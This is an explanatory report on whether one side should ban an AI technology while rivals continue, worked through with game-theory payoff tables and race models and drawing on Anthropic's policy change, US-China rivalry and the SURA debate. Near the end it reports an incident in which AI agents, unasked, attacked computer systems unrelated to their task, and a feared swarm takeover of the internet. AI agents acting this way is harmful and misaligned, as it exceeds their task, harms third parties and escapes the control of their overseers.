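# When one side bans an AI technology and its rivals keep using it

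## The choice when one side stops and the other does not

Governments, companies and other groups sometimes consider giving up an AI technology that they think is harmful while their rivals keep developing or using it. The side that stops may fall behind, and it may still suffer the harm, because damage from AI can spread beyond whoever caused it. Each side can then have reason to continue even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. Similar problems arise in arms control and climate policy, and writers on AI take much of their vocabulary from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In this report, the abstainer is the side that gives up the technology, and the adopter is the side that continues. A lone ban is a ban, pause or refusal by one side that its rivals do not match. In a joint ban, all the main rivals stop.

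Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, has faced this choice in public. In September 2023 it adopted a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its own systems. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. In the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, and that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.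 Anthropic adds that this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. It now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it ties some commitments to confidence that its competitors are doing the same.

Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave when it announced the new policy. It also cited tests too ambiguous to show whether a model is dangerous, slow action by governments, and high-level safeguards that a single company might find impossible to build. A company arguing that it should not have to stop has an interest in that conclusion, which is a reason to check its estimates of the risks but does not make its argument invalid. The simplest version of the case has two rivals, say Anthropic and OpenAI, one of which is deciding whether to stop.

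### What the ban covers, and who faces the choice

A ban on developing a technology differs from a ban on using it. A pause at the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones) leaves existing systems running. The open letter of March 2023 that prompted Juvshik to write about collective action in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* asked laboratories to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, but GPT-4 itself could stay in service. In the dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter of a pause says that the training of new models would slow, while inference, or running the models people use now, could go ahead as planned. A ban on use stops existing systems but can leave development going. A hospital that forbids a diagnostic tool gives up its benefits the same day, while engineers elsewhere may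 go on improving it.

The two kinds of ban also tend to address different harms. Some harms fall mainly on people where a technology is used. A police force that gives up facial recognition spares its own public the misidentifications, whatever the neighbouring force does, so a lone ban at least achieves its immediate purpose. The harder cases involve shared harm, which falls both on those who give up the technology and on those who use it. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon threatens other countries as well as the one that trained it.

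States, companies, professions and individuals can all face this choice. Among states, discussion centers on the rivalry between the United States and China, as in Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026). The heads of rival AI companies have begun to call for restraint, but Connor Martin argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that their competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely. A profession faces the choice if, for instance, an association of translators agrees to refuse machine drafts and translators outside it undercut its members' prices.

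*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) examines this choice for individuals. It starts from the finding that generative AI makes people more productive at many tasks, which gives each person a reason to use it. But what they produce with it becomes training material for later models, and models trained on the output of earlier ones can lose accuracy and diversity. In the paper's mathematical model, people work in pairs and share the benefit of their joint product equally, so part of the gain or loss from one person's use of AI goes to the other. The paper concludes that, without intervention, individually sensible adoption lowers everyone's welfare. How strongly this result applies in practice depends on how badly real systems degrade when they learn from their own output, but it does show that sensible individual choices can leave everyone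 worse off even without an arms race or a hostile rival.

Whether a ban is one-sided, and whether every side would gain from a joint one, depends on who counts as a side. Juvshik points out that if the United States regulated AI research at home, China and Japan could continue their own programmes, so a joint ban among American companies would still be one-sided among states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives an example from climate change. Polluting nations, which are long-lived, all end up worse off than if they had all cut emissions, but old and rich individuals pass most of the cost to people who are young or not yet born, and would gain nothing from joint restraint. An argument that all sides would prefer to stop therefore needs to specify who the sides are.

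### What the abstainer loses

A side that abstains alone can lose in three ways, which arguments about bans often fail to distinguish. It forgoes the technology's benefits, such as revenue or better medical diagnosis. It gives its rival a relative advantage, which is whatever an adopter gains at the expense of an abstainer, such as market share or military power. And it still suffers the shared harm that the rival causes.

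The abstainer suffers from that continuing harm, but the ban usually does not cause it. If the rival will adopt regardless, the rival's share of the harm occurs either way, and the abstainer's choice affects only the harm it would add by adopting too. "We would suffer the damage anyway" is therefore a weaker argument for adopting than it sounds, unless a second adopter would add nothing to the damage. Anthropic also argues that the danger grows when a careful developer leaves the field to careless ones. If that is right, the ban itself causes some harm, and the abstainer should count it.

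The adopter may be free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the free rider problem as one in which a group could produce something good for all its members, but each has an incentive to leave the work to the others. The work can consist of holding back, as when factories limit pollution or one side bans a harmful technology. The incentive is strong when each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others do, when a member loses more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and when one member's choice has little effect on the choices of the rest. Juvshik applies the idea to AI companies, arguing that those that continue during a voluntary pause get ahead of those that halt, and later also benefit from the safer technology the pause was meant to bring about. The last of the three conditions is the most doubtful in AI, since there are few frontier developers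 and they watch each other closely.

Free riding and relative advantage are separate temptations. A free rider benefits from another side's reduction in harm without sharing the burden of achieving it. A side that takes relative advantage gains because its rival has become weaker, and it could gain even if the rival's restraint had reduced no harm.

### The choice as a table of payoffs

Game theorists represent this choice as a table. Each of two sides either abstains from the technology or adopts it, which gives four possible outcomes. Each side has a payoff for each outcome, which is a number for how good the outcome is for that side, all things considered. A choice is dominant if it is better for a side whatever the other side does. An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each side, from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone.

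The best-known such game, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole, and if both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent. Two sides deciding whether to ban an AI technology face the same dilemma if each does better by adopting it, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither adopted it.

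Some numbers help to show when a contest over AI has this form. They are an illustration and do not estimate the value of any real technology. Suppose that an adopter gains a benefit *b* = 2. If it adopts alone, it also takes *a* = 3 from the abstainer. And suppose that each adopter adds harm *h* to both sides. The payoffs are then:

- both abstain: 0 each
- lone adopter: *b* + *a* − *h* = 5 − *h*
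- lone abstainer: −*a* − *h* = −3 − *h*
- both adopt: *b* − 2*h* = 2 − 2*h* each, since neither can take anything from the other

With *h* = 4 the table looks like this, with side A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | 0, 0 | −7, 1 |
| **A adopts** | 1, −7 | −6, −6 |

If B abstains, A gets 1 by adopting and 0 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets −6 by adopting and −7 by abstaining. Adopting is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning for B. Joint adoption is the only equilibrium, and it gives each side −6 when both could have had 0. Each side needs to know only its own payoffs to choose adoption, so the bad result doesn't depend on either side misjudging the other. Trust would not help, because A would adopt even if it were certain that B would abstain.

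The table also shows the two temptations separately. If A keeps adopting while B switches from adopting to abstaining, A gains seven points, going from −6 to 1. Four of those points come from harm that B no longer causes, a benefit A gets as a free rider. The other three are relative advantage.

The game changes with *h*. A side that adopts gets 5 − *h* instead of 0 if its rival abstains, and 2 − 2*h* instead of −3 − *h* if its rival adopts. Adopting changes its payoff by 5 − *h* in both cases, so adopting is dominant when *h* is below 5. Abstaining together beats adopting together when 2 − 2*h* is below 0, which means *h* is above 1. If *h* is below 1, the technology does more good than harm even when everyone has it, and a ban is a mistake, whether unilateral or joint. Between 1 and 5, the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Above 5, abstaining is dominant, and a side should stop even if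 its rival never does.

The relative advantage *a* cancels out when both sides adopt, so a larger advantage for a lone adopter does not make joint adoption any better. It does raise the upper limit of the prisoner's dilemma range, which is *a* + *b*. With *a* = 10, the range would run from 1 to 12 instead of from 1 to 5. Competition can therefore keep both sides using a technology that neither would choose if it had no rival.

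### When the first adopter does all the damage

In the cases so far, each adopter adds its own share of harm, but a single adopter can be enough to cause some harms in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that one polluter may be enough to spoil. Similarly, one AI system outside anyone's control might be enough to cause a catastrophe. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) bases its model of two countries on a harm of this kind, which falls on both once either of them accelerates.

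Suppose the whole harm *H* strikes both sides as soon as anyone adopts, and a second adopter adds nothing to it. The lone adopter gets 5 − *H*, the lone abstainer gets −3 − *H*, and two adopters get 2 − *H* each. If *H* is below 2, joint adoption is still best. If *H* is between 2 and 5, the two sides face a prisoner's dilemma as before, but without the free riding. An abstainer facing an adopter prevents no harm, so the adopter gains only the relative advantage from the other's restraint.

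When *H* is above 5, a side does better to abstain if its rival abstains, because adopting would harm both sides. If its rival adopts, it still does better to adopt, by the same five points however large *H* becomes. This is an assurance game with two equilibria, joint abstention and joint adoption, and both sides prefer joint abstention. Game theorists also call it a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story that goes back to Rousseau, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare gets nothing, and in this version of the game a side that bans the technology alone is in the same position.

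Here trust does matter, and how much a side needs depends on the size of the harm, *H*. Let *q* be the chance that the rival will abstain. Whatever the rival does, a side that abstains gives up five points: the benefit of 2, plus the 3 that it either fails to take from an abstainer or loses to an adopter. Abstaining prevents *H* only if the rival also abstains, so it is the better choice when *q* × *H* is more than 5. With *H* = 6, a side should stop only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that its rival will too. With *H* = 20, anything above 25 per cent is enough. Two sides that both regard the harm as enormous can therefore have good reason to stop even if each is quite suspicious of the other.

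Disagreement about the harm may be a bigger obstacle than suspicion. Suppose A puts *H* at 6 and B puts it at 4. A would abstain if B did, but by B's estimate adopting is dominant. A knows this, so it adopts too. Each side ends up below 0 by its own estimate, although only B would have adopted if the other had abstained. An observer who saw only their actions could not tell which side was more worried about the harm.

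### Falling behind, and the second adopter

Setting the two versions side by side at a harm of 6 shows how little separates them:

| Payoff to one side, harm of 6 | Each adopter adds harm | First adopter causes all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 |
| It adopts alone | −1 | −1 |
| It abstains alone | −9 | −9 |
| Both adopt | −10 | −4 |

Only the last row differs, and it reverses the best choice for a side whose rival has already adopted. That side should stay out if a second adopter would add as much harm as the first, because staying out gives it −9 and adopting gives it −10. If a second adopter would add no harm, it should adopt, because it then gets −4 instead of −9.

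In both columns the lone abstainer finishes eight points behind the lone adopter. The gap is the same at every level of harm because the harm hits both sides equally. It is eight points whether *h* is 0.5, where a ban would be foolish, or 6, where a lone ban is right. So even a correct prediction that the abstainer will fall behind does not show that adopting is the better choice. It would show that only for a side that cared about nothing except its rank, and two such sides would see no gain in a joint ban either.

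The value of a lone ban depends on how much danger a second developer adds. With real technologies, the second adds some danger, but less than the first. Suppose each developer has an independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is 10 per cent, a second developer raises the total from 10 to 19 per cent, adding almost as much danger as the first. If it is 90 per cent, the second raises the total from 90 to 99 per cent, adding a tenth as much. So the more certain someone is that any developer will cause disaster, the smaller the share of the risk they should expect a lone ban to remove, and the more they need a joint one. If developers share the same methods, and so the same flaws, their chances are no longer independent and the second adds less. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021), which summarises a review written with Seth Baum, makes the general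 point that it matters whether an outcome depends mainly on one actor or on contributions from many, and that cooperation is easier where individual and collective interests mostly align.

### Three views and the questions between them

People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about what to do, because they put different numbers into it.

On one view, a one-sided ban only helps the rivals who keep using the technology. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive made this argument when the company dropped its promise to pause, saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It is often unclear whether people who hold this view have a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game in mind, but in both games a side that abstains alone does worse than if it had matched its rival.

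Others hold that rivals would stop together if they could trust each other. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint at the frontier is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Boris Babic and Brian Wong write in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. But as the example would predict, restraint is rational only if each side has enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Wagman (2026) builds a proposal around this condition in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*.

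The remaining view is that one side should stop first to change what the other does. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which a frontier laboratory would halt its capability research alone, move the staff to product work and to alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), and resume training if its rivals did not pause too. The payoff table cannot represent this strategy because it assumes both sides choose once and at the same time, whereas real rivals can watch each other and react.

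These views differ on four questions of fact. One is how long a leader could halt before the follower draws level. This catch-up time determines the size of *a* for a short pause. It depends partly on diffusion, the spread of knowledge from leader to follower through publications, copying or released models, because a follower that has been learning from the leader may slow down when the leader does. Another question is how much a ban on use harms the people who live under it. This harm is *b* in the example, and it may be far larger for a medical tool than for a weapon.

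The choice to stop also depends on whether rivals will follow. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy. This is some evidence that companies follow a rival's example, but writing a framework is much easier for a company than halting its training runs. If rivals do agree to stop, someone has to be able to check that they have. In an assurance game with *H* = 6, inspections that raised each side's confidence in the other from 70 to 90 per cent would be enough to make each side abstain instead of adopting. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections would change nothing unless there were also a penalty for cheating.

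## The view that banning alone only helps those who continue

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out an emergency moratorium on AI in a CNN interview in September 2026. "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," he said, presumably meaning "overtake", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). A cabinet member, an AI company and at least one writer who favors a worldwide pause on AI have made similar arguments. The strongest version of the argument concerns states and has four steps.

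### The case for states

This view begins with dominance. If China stopped developing frontier AI, the United States would gain by continuing, and if China continued, the United States would lose by stopping. American officials therefore do better to continue whatever they expect China to do, and Chinese officials can reason the same way. In the earlier illustration, this holds as long as the harm an adopter adds is less than the sum of its benefit and its relative advantage.

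The argument is strong only if a lead in AI is harder to reverse than a lead in an ordinary industry such as car making, where a country can win back lost market share. A lead in AI may be decisive, or it may grow by itself. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, describes how this could happen. A laboratory with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, and as AI models take over more of the research, the best models help to build their successors. Anthropic also expects frontier AI to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and thinks a government could deploy a new military capability within weeks. If so, a country that pauses for six months may lose much more than six months of progress.

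The third step is that shared harm would reach the abstainer anyway, so a lone ban prevents nothing if a single adopter is enough to cause all of it. The last step is that a lone ban also does harm, because somebody will be at the frontier, and if a careful or trusted developer leaves, a less careful or less trusted one takes over. This effect does not have to be large to change which choice is better. In the earlier illustration, with a harm of 6 from each adopter, the lone abstainer gets −9 and two adopters get −10 each, so stopping alone is slightly better. If the rival becomes more dangerous once it leads, and the harm it causes rises from 6 to 8, the lone abstainer gets −11 and would have done better to continue.

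Anthropic considers China both less careful with AI and less to be trusted with it, which are separate faults. On trust, it argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI may free them from that need. A government could misuse AI in this way while keeping it under control. On carefulness, Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety tests. It also cites a test by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 8 per cent for American models. These figures are good evidence that American laboratories take more precautions against misuse, but much weaker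 evidence about who would keep control of a far stronger system.

### How far its supporters take it

Johnson draws a broad conclusion from the rivalry with China. Two days after the interview, Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) reported his view that AI companies can regulate themselves. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) describes him as warning that China will pull ahead if the government even begins to regulate AI development. The four steps do not support his conclusion, because they are about a side that gives up the frontier. A law that required safety tests or better security might delay developers somewhat without making them give it up.

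Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent puts the stakes higher. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported in June that he ranked this danger first. In September he said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if Beijing comes out on top (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026), and added that nothing else would matter then. Taken literally, this means that losing to China would be worse than any harm AI might do, so no estimate of that harm could justify stopping alone.

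Bessent does think Beijing will talk. Stan (2026) reports in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* that he said in October the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents with China. By November the two governments had set up a dialogue on what he calls "super intelligence". *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue covers model testing and communication about serious incidents but involves no commitment to slow down.

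Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow down but opposes a halt. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) calls for companies to take enough time to make their models safe while training and technical progress continue. It argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on alignment. Amodei proposes that every frontier company let outside evaluators work inside it, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as possible. Letting in evaluators is the only one of these steps that Anthropic committed to taking alone.

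In November Amodei was blunter, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic was nevertheless taking some steps alone by then, including a short delay to its next training run. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping or pausing: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The first reason applies only to a ban that authoritarian states do not join, whereas the benefits count against even a joint ban.

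That fear is also a reason for a country to continue, which doesn't make it a reason for a particular company to do so. If Anthropic stopped while OpenAI and Google carried on, frontier AI development would remain in the United States. To justify staying at the frontier, an American company has to claim that it is more careful than its American rivals, or that its departure would noticeably weaken the country's lead.

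### How a race wears down caution

Both sides may also become less careful because they are racing. Anthropic warns that if American and Chinese laboratories were nearly level, they would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a mathematical model of this pressure in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, teams decide how many precautions to take. According to a summary by Abraham and colleagues, these decisions and the likelihood of disaster depend on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to one another and how uncertain their information is.

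A simple example of such a race, with illustrative numbers, shows why. Each team has a skill score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's caution is the chance that its AI is safe. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if it loses or there is a disaster.

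Suppose two teams have scores of 0.8 and 0.5, and both know this. The weaker team has nothing to lose by dropping all its caution, which gives it a result of 0.5. To stay ahead, the stronger team must therefore keep its caution just below its lead of 0.3. Two scores picked at random are a third apart on average, so the average risk of disaster is 67 per cent. With five teams, the top two scores are a sixth apart on average, and the risk is 83 per cent.

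If no team knows any of the scores, including its own, a little extra caution no longer means certain defeat. A team's prospects are its caution multiplied by its chance of winning. Raising caution by 0.01 lowers that chance by about 0.01, so the product is highest when caution equals the chance of winning. Two evenly placed teams each have a 1/2 chance of winning, so the best level of caution for each is 1/2. With five such teams, it is 1/5.

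| Average risk of disaster | Teams know no scores | Teams know every score |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge, because teams that learn they are almost level have to give up nearly all their caution. Hostility also adds to the danger. If each team valued a rival's safe win half as much as its own, the stronger team could raise its caution from 0.3 to 0.6. The weaker team could then overtake it only by cutting its own caution below 0.3, and it would rather let the stronger team finish than win at that risk. People who believe that nothing else would matter if the rival won are in the most hostile version of the race, where teams take the greatest risks.

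This race offers less support for the case against a lone ban than one might expect, because the teams drop their caution only when a rival is close behind. If one of two teams quits, the other has no rival and can be as careful as it likes. With three teams that know each other's scores, the average gap between one team and the next is a quarter. If the leader quits, the second team takes over with the same average lead, and the risk stays at 75 per cent. If the second team quits instead, the leader's average lead doubles and the risk falls to 50 per cent. A departure can raise the risk only if the team that leaves would have taken more care than the others in the same position.

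### Two countries and one prize

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model does not explain why anyone would enter the race. Abraham and colleagues at RAND study when two countries would choose to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

Each of two countries picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and agree on all the stakes. Exactly one country will develop AGI and receive a prize for being first. The other receives a different prize as the technology spreads to it. If both move at the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, but a country that accelerates alone has a better chance than its rival. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which represents a catastrophe such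 as war or the loss of control over the AI.

With illustrative prizes of 100 and 20, each country can expect 60 at equal speeds, the average of the two. If a country that accelerates alone comes first four times out of five, it can expect 84 and the slower country 36. The shared cost then reduces these amounts in every outcome except joint restraint.

| Payoff to one country | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 40 |
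|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline pace | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 74 | 44 |
| It keeps to the baseline alone | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

With a cost of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 40, each would rather hold back if the other does, so they are in an assurance game. The boundary is 24, which is how much a country raises its expected prize by accelerating alone. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared cost is less than the increase in a country's chance of coming first multiplied by the difference between the prizes.

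As in the earlier game, where the first adopter does all the damage, a country whose rival accelerates gains by accelerating too. Here it gains the same 24 points however large the shared cost is. This supports the view that restraint by one side alone is a mistake even when the danger is enormous. The result assumes that a second accelerating country adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's limitations and note that the countries' strategies would change if it were false.

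They also let the countries choose again in each round, with some chance that AGI arrives before the next one. A country can then hold back for as long as its rival does, and accelerate permanently if the rival breaks the arrangement. With the shared cost again at 10, and equal returns from the two speeds until AGI arrives, a country that breaks the arrangement gains 24 points if AGI arrives in that round. Otherwise both countries accelerate from then on, and it loses its head start. Either way it incurs the shared cost of 10. Restraint is worth keeping up if the chance of AGI in each round is below 10 in 24, or about 42 per cent. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice what its rival is doing and respond, so rivals who can see each other clearly can sustain restraint until closer to AGI's arrival.

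Neither pace in this model is a ban, since the slower country is still trying to build AGI. Suppose a country could also leave the race. Its rival would then be certain to come first at either pace, so accelerating would bring it only the shared cost. If the rival understood this and slowed down, the country that left would receive the smaller prize of 20 and avoid the cost, whereas two racing countries each receive 60 minus the cost. Leaving would then be better than racing for any cost above 40. But the rival might not slow down if it expected the other country to come back or had a third competitor to worry about.

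### The same argument among companies

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, applied this reasoning to companies and their employees in his autumn 2026 essay *Against SURA*. SURA is his name for the strategy "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously have a moral duty to stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. It also calls on employees who take alignment seriously, including those who work on safety, to resign, and on countries that take it seriously to ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. By definition, SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", and Irving objects that this excludes the conditional pauses he defends.

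*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduces a later reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that care most about alignment. He calls the work towards a global pause Plan A, and nearly everything else Plan C. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik, who opposes Plan C, summarises how it would go in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The careful companies would race now and widen their lead over the others as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves and turn their full effort to making one system safe. They would then release it at the last possible moment before the less careful companies catch up.

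Plan C needs both a lead and people who will use it well. If careful companies were a year ahead at the critical moment, they would have up to a year for safety work. If they stopped today, their rivals would catch up before anyone had built the system that needed the safety work, and the staff who might have made it safe would have gone elsewhere. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, Decker (2026) similarly argues that monitoring and delays are expensive, so a company needs a lead and some market power to sustain them. If the leaders paused, Decker argues, the companies behind would catch up and the field would turn to riskier strategies. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years. On that estimate, companies that paused now would use up their lead before it was much use.

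According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks Plan A is best but will probably not happen, so a large share of the good outcomes come from Plan C. He accuses SURA's supporters of wrecking Plan C to improve the odds of Plan A. Whether that is a bad trade depends on the probabilities. Suppose a joint pause would prevent disaster and has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and Plan C works half the time without one. The total chance of a good outcome is then 60 per cent. If the careful companies' leaving would cut Plan C's chance from 50 to 30 per cent, it must also raise the chance of a joint pause to at least 43 per cent to make up for the loss. If Plan C's chance would instead fall from 10 to 5 per cent, the chance of a pause would only have to rise from 20 to just over 24 per cent.

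Much of this dispute is therefore about how hard alignment is, as Alexander recognises. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks SURA could make sense to someone who believes that alignment is close to hopeless, at least under the conditions of Plan C. It could also make sense to someone who believes that racing to superintelligence is wrong in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, or that resignations help to bring about a pause. Alexander adds that SURA would damage even Plan A's chances, whereas Mowshowitz expects reasonable versions of SURA to help both plans.

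Alexander replies by comparing the choice to war and nuclear weapons. He thinks war is evil but would not demand that Ukraine surrender, and he would like a world without nuclear weapons but does not think a country should disarm while its enemies stay armed. Pace answers with examples in which the weapon would kill its owner's people along with the enemy's. The nuclear comparison illustrates Alexander's point that wanting everyone to disarm does not commit a country to disarming alone. It also assumes that a country can own such a weapon without setting it off, and much of the disagreement is about whether that is true of superintelligent AI.

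### Where the argument can fail

All these versions assume a large relative advantage, and the evidence for one is mixed. Anthropic thinks the word "race" is misleading because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing contest. A side that falls behind in such a contest can recover, unless leads compound, as Anthropic also argues. Yet Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier with much less computing power, partly by evading export controls and partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. If followers can copy this well, a lead is worth less and a country that pauses loses less. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the second country might benefit from the first one's work. If the prizes for first and second place were 60 and 50 instead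 of 100 and 20, a country would gain only 3 points by accelerating, and any shared cost above 3 would end the prisoner's dilemma.

Supporters of the view also tend to treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, though Amodei is an exception. He describes a "race to the top" in which other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices. He writes that when new recruits tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. This does not show that rivals would match a halt to training, because a practice that attracts staff is far easier to copy. But someone who relies on this influence cannot assume that rivals would ignore a halt.

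Even Plan C depends on rivals stopping together. The careful companies have to agree to pause when superintelligence is close and they would gain the most by breaking the agreement. In the repeated version of RAND's model, this is when restraint is hardest to sustain, because AGI may arrive before anyone can respond to a betrayal. Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to agree. If they do, the early racing will have brought the dangerous moment closer without producing any safety work.

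The most important assumption is that the adopter can control what it builds. In RAND's model one country always receives the first prize, even if it also suffers losses from a catastrophe. But an AI system that nobody controls would give its builder no advantage. If acceleration brings a 50 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both countries get nothing, a lone accelerator can expect 42 instead of 84, which is less than the 60 it would get from joint restraint. A country whose rival is already accelerating still does better by joining in, with 30 against 18, though the gain has halved from 24 points to 12. But if the second accelerator adds an independent 50 per cent chance of its own, the chance that neither loses control drops to 25 per cent. Joining in is then worth only 15, compared with 18 for keeping to a slower pace. With these prizes, a country whose rival is accelerating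 does better by staying slow whenever each accelerator has more than a 40 per cent chance of losing control.

Amodei accepts the principle, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He does not claim that developers already know how to control AI. One of his reasons for slowing down is an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, without being asked, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks developers can solve the problem with more time, but the incident weakens the claim that the danger lies mainly with whoever would replace today's leaders, because OpenAI is one of those leaders. Amodei says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

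## The view that rivals would stop together if they could trust each other

If an AI that escaped control would ruin its builder along with everyone else, no side wants to win the race to build one, and each side races only because it fears the others will. Such a race is an assurance game, in which rivals who trusted each other enough would stop together.

Scholars of international relations had the same disagreement about weapons. When one state arms, others feel less safe and arm too, which leaves all of them less secure. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Robert Jervis analysed this problem in 1978 both as a prisoner's dilemma and as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. Katja Grace applied similar doubts to AI in a 2023 Time article, arguing that people in an arms race can talk, make commitments and check whether others keep theirs.

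### How much danger it takes

The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the argument to a short calculation. Two sides decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If both try, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner may lose control of the AI, which would be a disaster for both sides. If the winner keeps control, it gains as much as the loser loses.

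Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, a loss −1 and the disaster −9. The payoffs then depend on how likely the winner is to lose control:

| Payoff to one side | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| It holds back alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |

With a 5 per cent chance of disaster, each side does better by building whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20 per cent chance, each side would rather hold back if its rival does, so they are in an assurance game. The game changes at 10 per cent. In general, it changes when the chance of disaster equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the disaster.

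The post answers Hunter Ash's claim that mutual restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". By the post's calculation, 50% would be the threshold only for someone who thought disaster would be at most as bad as winning would be good. Ash also argued that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because building a superintelligence and releasing it are the same act. The post accepts this difference but draws the opposite conclusion. Building bombs is a prisoner's dilemma, but firing them at a country that can fire back is an assurance game, and building an AI that may escape control is more like firing.

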